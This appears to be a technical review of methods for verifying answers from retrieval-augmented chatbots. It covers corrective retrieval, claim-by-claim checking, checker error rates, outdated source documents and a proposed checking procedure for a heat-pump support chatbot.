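When the retrieved text is insufficient, a chatbot can refuse to answer or look elsewhere. Two early designs made this choice automatically. One of them, Self-RAG (2023), trains the language model to write special marks alongside its answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these marks record whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the statement and whether the response is useful. The model drafts a response for each retrieved passage. *Review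 of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) explains that the system then continues with the drafts that score best on these marks.

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small evaluator that scores each retrieved passage. If at least one passage scores above an upper cut-off, the system keeps the useful parts of the retrieved text. If all the passages score below a lower cut-off, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the retrieved text and the web results.

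*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) describes a version of the system rebuilt with free components. This version raised accuracy on questions about little-known people and things from 51.4% to 54.4%. An analysis of nine examples suggested that the evaluator mainly matches names. The evaluator usually approved the passages for questions about a person's religion, but only 5% of the answers to those questions were correct. It also rated 88.3% of a set of science questions as ambiguous, probably because it was trained on a different kind of question.

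This evaluator would be a poor choice for telling an HP-250 brochure from an HP-250 data sheet, since both contain the right name. Web search is also a doubtful fallback for an internal pressure limit because it may find another maker's pump, so referring the technician to a person is safer.

Later systems still use a corrective round but are designed to use it less often. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a chatbot for a scientific facility that first runs a quick self-critique to fix simple failures. It starts the more resource-intensive corrective round only if, for example, less than half of the evidence supports the draft.

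### Checking an answer claim by claim

A check after generation usually splits the answer into individual claims and compares each with a passage. If the chatbot writes that the HP-250 has a limit of 3 bar and needs yearly servicing, the checker tests those two claims separately and labels each as supported, contradicted or not covered.

The checker needs to consider the passages together. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, note that if a program scores each passage separately and takes the highest score, one promising passage can hide a missing fact. If it averages the scores, several irrelevant passages can hide a contradiction. Their method combines both kinds of evidence with measures of disagreement. When the system answered 30% of the questions, the method reduced the share of unsupported answers from 25.9% to 16.4%.

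The trained checker scored 0.91 to GPT-4o's 0.73 on the benchmark it was built for, but only 0.33 to GPT-4o's 0.74 at detecting hallucinations in another collection. A firm should therefore test a checker on errors from its own chatbot.

Asking a model to quote the source before giving a verdict seems to reduce serious errors. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) checks spoken legal and clinical claims against source documents. On 141 claims, the model made 13 serious errors when asked directly for a verdict, most of which called a true claim false. It made 5 when it first restated the claim and quoted the source. Overall accuracy was about 80% either way, because the model declined to give a verdict more often with the second prompt. An ordinary program can also confirm that an exact quotation appears in the passage.

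### How often checkers are wrong

The best published checkers still make many mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, about the same as the best single model's. On ExpertQA, which contains experts' questions from many fields, the leading systems reached about 60%, while guessing would give 50%. Two of the models inside the checker, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only 67% of unsupported ones.

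Automatic checking has similar problems in law. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared the program RefChecker with a legal expert on 838 claims. RefChecker found one of the seven contradictions in claims about EU data protection law and a third of the 24 in claims about Luxembourg's civil code. It also raised many false alarms, so its F1 scores for contradictions were 4.4% and 28.1%. The test used an old version of GPT-4 and contained few contradictions, so a newer checker may do much better.

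The most detailed recent audit is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* by Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026). They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory, then had GPT-4.1 mini check each claim against five passages from heart treatment guidelines. They repeated this three times with four search settings and examined all 606 rejected claims by hand.

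| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejected claims that were real errors | 45–51% |
| Known errors caught in a single run | 36–41% |
| Known errors caught in at least one of three runs | 71–80% |
| Accepted claims that were wrong | 3.2% (95% interval 0.7–6.7%) |

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a real error, but they counted only errors in claims that the checker still rejected. They also estimate that the checker accepted about 452 wrong claims, more than the 284 it rightly rejected. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a doctor's review of 100 accepted claims, five of which were wrong, but it suggests that 1.7% is much too low.

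The errors that got through were mostly slight changes to a number or to the strength of a recommendation. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A wrong pressure limit would be the same kind of error.

Automatic rewriting can introduce new errors. The correction step introduced 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers. In *FinGround* (2026), a financial system, regeneration introduced an error in 4.1% of claims. When an answer fails a check, withholding it is safer than having the model repair it.

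Some measures did help. Limiting the checker's search to the right guideline and section raised the share of rejections that were real errors from 47% to 51%. A second, stronger model also helped identify which claims a person should review. Among the accepted claims that the doctor examined, 3 of the 11 that this model flagged were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

Better search would also prevent many false alarms. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which a checker failed to accept a supported claim about a research paper. In 91.3% of them, the checker was too strict or the search missed the supporting passage.

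### When the passage itself is wrong

Even a perfect claim check only shows that an answer agrees with a passage, so the answer can still be what *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls "grounded but incorrect". For the heat-pump chatbot, the data sheet might contain a typo, a later bulletin might have replaced the manual's limit, or the checker might mistake an HP-200 passage that lacks its heading for one about the HP-250.

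In Das and colleagues' results for GPT-5 with embedding search, about 40% of the claims in answers about EU data protection law did not match the reference answer. The retrieved text supported most of these claims (35% of all claims), so a support check would have passed them. Some were probably true details that the reference answer had left out, so 35% is an upper limit on the false claims that a support check would pass.

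Outdated text can mislead even a model that would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without it. A claim checker that checks against the same document would approve the outdated answer.

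Showing the model the dates of the document and the question helped only a little. Stating when the advice stopped applying helped much more, and Qwen2.5-72B then switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Smaller models improved less. A passage from an old manual should therefore carry a note such as "replaced by a service bulletin on 1 March" as well as its publication date.

If no one needs the superseded text, removing it from the search is safer still. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary RAG that had to answer gave the old value for 15–40% of questions about software changes. Deleting old values before the search reduced this to at most 3%.

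The program can't rely on another similarity search to find the correction. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a question about a software flaw ranked the note announcing the fix 420th among 2,300 documents because the note used different words. A bulletin about the HP-200 should therefore have an explicit link to the manual page it changes.

Comparing the answer with another source can catch an error in the passage, but only if that source is independent and reliable. The model's memory is a weak source even for public facts, as GRAB-RAG's checks showed. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), five models answered questions about texts that had received official corrections. Of the answers that gave either the corrected or the uncorrected version, 45% gave the uncorrected one.

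A structured database is usually better. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) added a database of medical facts to a claim checker. Where this changed the verdict, the checker's agreement with people rose from 63.4% to 69.8%. If the heat-pump maker's engineers keep a table of approved limits, a program can compare the number in the answer with the table. But then the chatbot should probably take the number directly from the table.

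### A procedure for the heat-pump chatbot

These checks work best together because they catch different errors. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and none of the studies tested it as a whole.

| Step | Main error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filter by model number and current version | Text about another product or an old rule | Keeping labels accurate |
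| 2. Search with keywords and embeddings, then rerank | A right passage that embedding search ranks too low | A second index and a reranker |
| 3. Apply a loose cut-off | Greetings and unrelated questions | Tuning on labelled questions |
| 4. Check whether the text is sufficient | Related text that lacks the answer | One model call per question |
| 5. Answer with a quotation, or abstain and refer to a person | A guess presented as a fact | Staff time for referred questions |
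| 6. Verify the quotation and each claim | An invented quotation or altered number | One or more further model calls |

Suppose a technician asks for the HP-250's pressure limit. If the filter leaves no passages, the chatbot refers the question to the support desk. If only a brochure remains, the sufficiency check has to detect that the brochure gives no limit. If the data sheet remains, the chatbot gives the limit and quotes the line it comes from, with the product name and the document's date.

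The cut-off can be loose because a better check follows it. When the chatbot abstains, it should tell the technician what it did find. The company can use the referred questions to decide which documents to add.

In the last step, a program checks that the quotation is in the passage and that the numbers and units in the answer match the quotation. *AuditKIT* (2026) includes several checks that need no language model, such as whether the cited documents were current on the relevant date. Then a model other than the one that wrote the answer compares each claim with the quotation. If either check fails, the chatbot withholds the answer and refers the question.

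For questions with several parts, the company could also check that the answer covers each one. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested a check that searches again for missing parts. It raised average answer quality from 3.60 to 4.31 out of 5, but also raised average response time from 78 to 169 seconds. Despite the word "verification" in the title, this check looks for missing parts rather than false statements. It also needs a limit on repeated searches, since the manuals may not answer every part.

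Model calls need not cost much. In the cardiology study, a complete run of answering, checking and correcting cost about 1.7 cents. The extra waiting time and the work of labelling documents will probably matter more to the company.

### Measuring the whole procedure

The company can set aside some of the labelled questions it collected for tuning and test the procedure on them. It should record where the chatbot stopped each question and whether each final answer was correct. The table uses invented results for 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions.

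| Questions left after | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and search | 790 | 150 |
| Loose cut-off | 775 | 110 |
| Sufficiency check | 710 | 20 |
| Verification | 680 | 12 |

The chatbot answers 692 of the 1,000 questions, so its coverage is 69.2%. It wrongly refuses 120 of the 800 answerable questions (15%) and answers 12 of the 200 unanswerable ones (6%). If another 20 of its answers are wrong even though the documents contain the right one, 32 of the 692 answers are wrong (4.6%). A single accuracy figure would not separate wrong refusals from wrong answers.

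In this example, the sufficiency check stops 90 of the 110 unanswerable questions that reach it, but verification stops only 8 of the remaining 20. Real results may well be similar, because a passage that misleads one model is likely to mislead another. Multiplying the error rates from separate tests would therefore make the procedure look safer than it is. To measure what each check contributes, the company can rerun the test without that check.

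Measuring only one kind of error can hide an increase in another. Ren changed the prompt of the medical assistant for midwives so that it would refuse less often. Failures caused by refusals fell from 27 to 7, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Automatic scores can also be misleading. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a model given no documents scored 0.978 out of 1 for faithfulness because there was no text for its answers to contradict.

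The test should also include planted faults. The company can remove the heading from an HP-200 table, put a superseded manual back into the collection or change one digit in a correct answer, then check which step detects the fault. For unanswerable questions, replacing the HP-250 data sheet with a similar page is better than deleting it, because a classifier may otherwise learn to treat a short prompt as a sign that the answer is missing.

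Finally, someone who knows the products should read a random sample of the answers that passed every check, to find errors the checks missed. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the reader finds no errors in 200 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.
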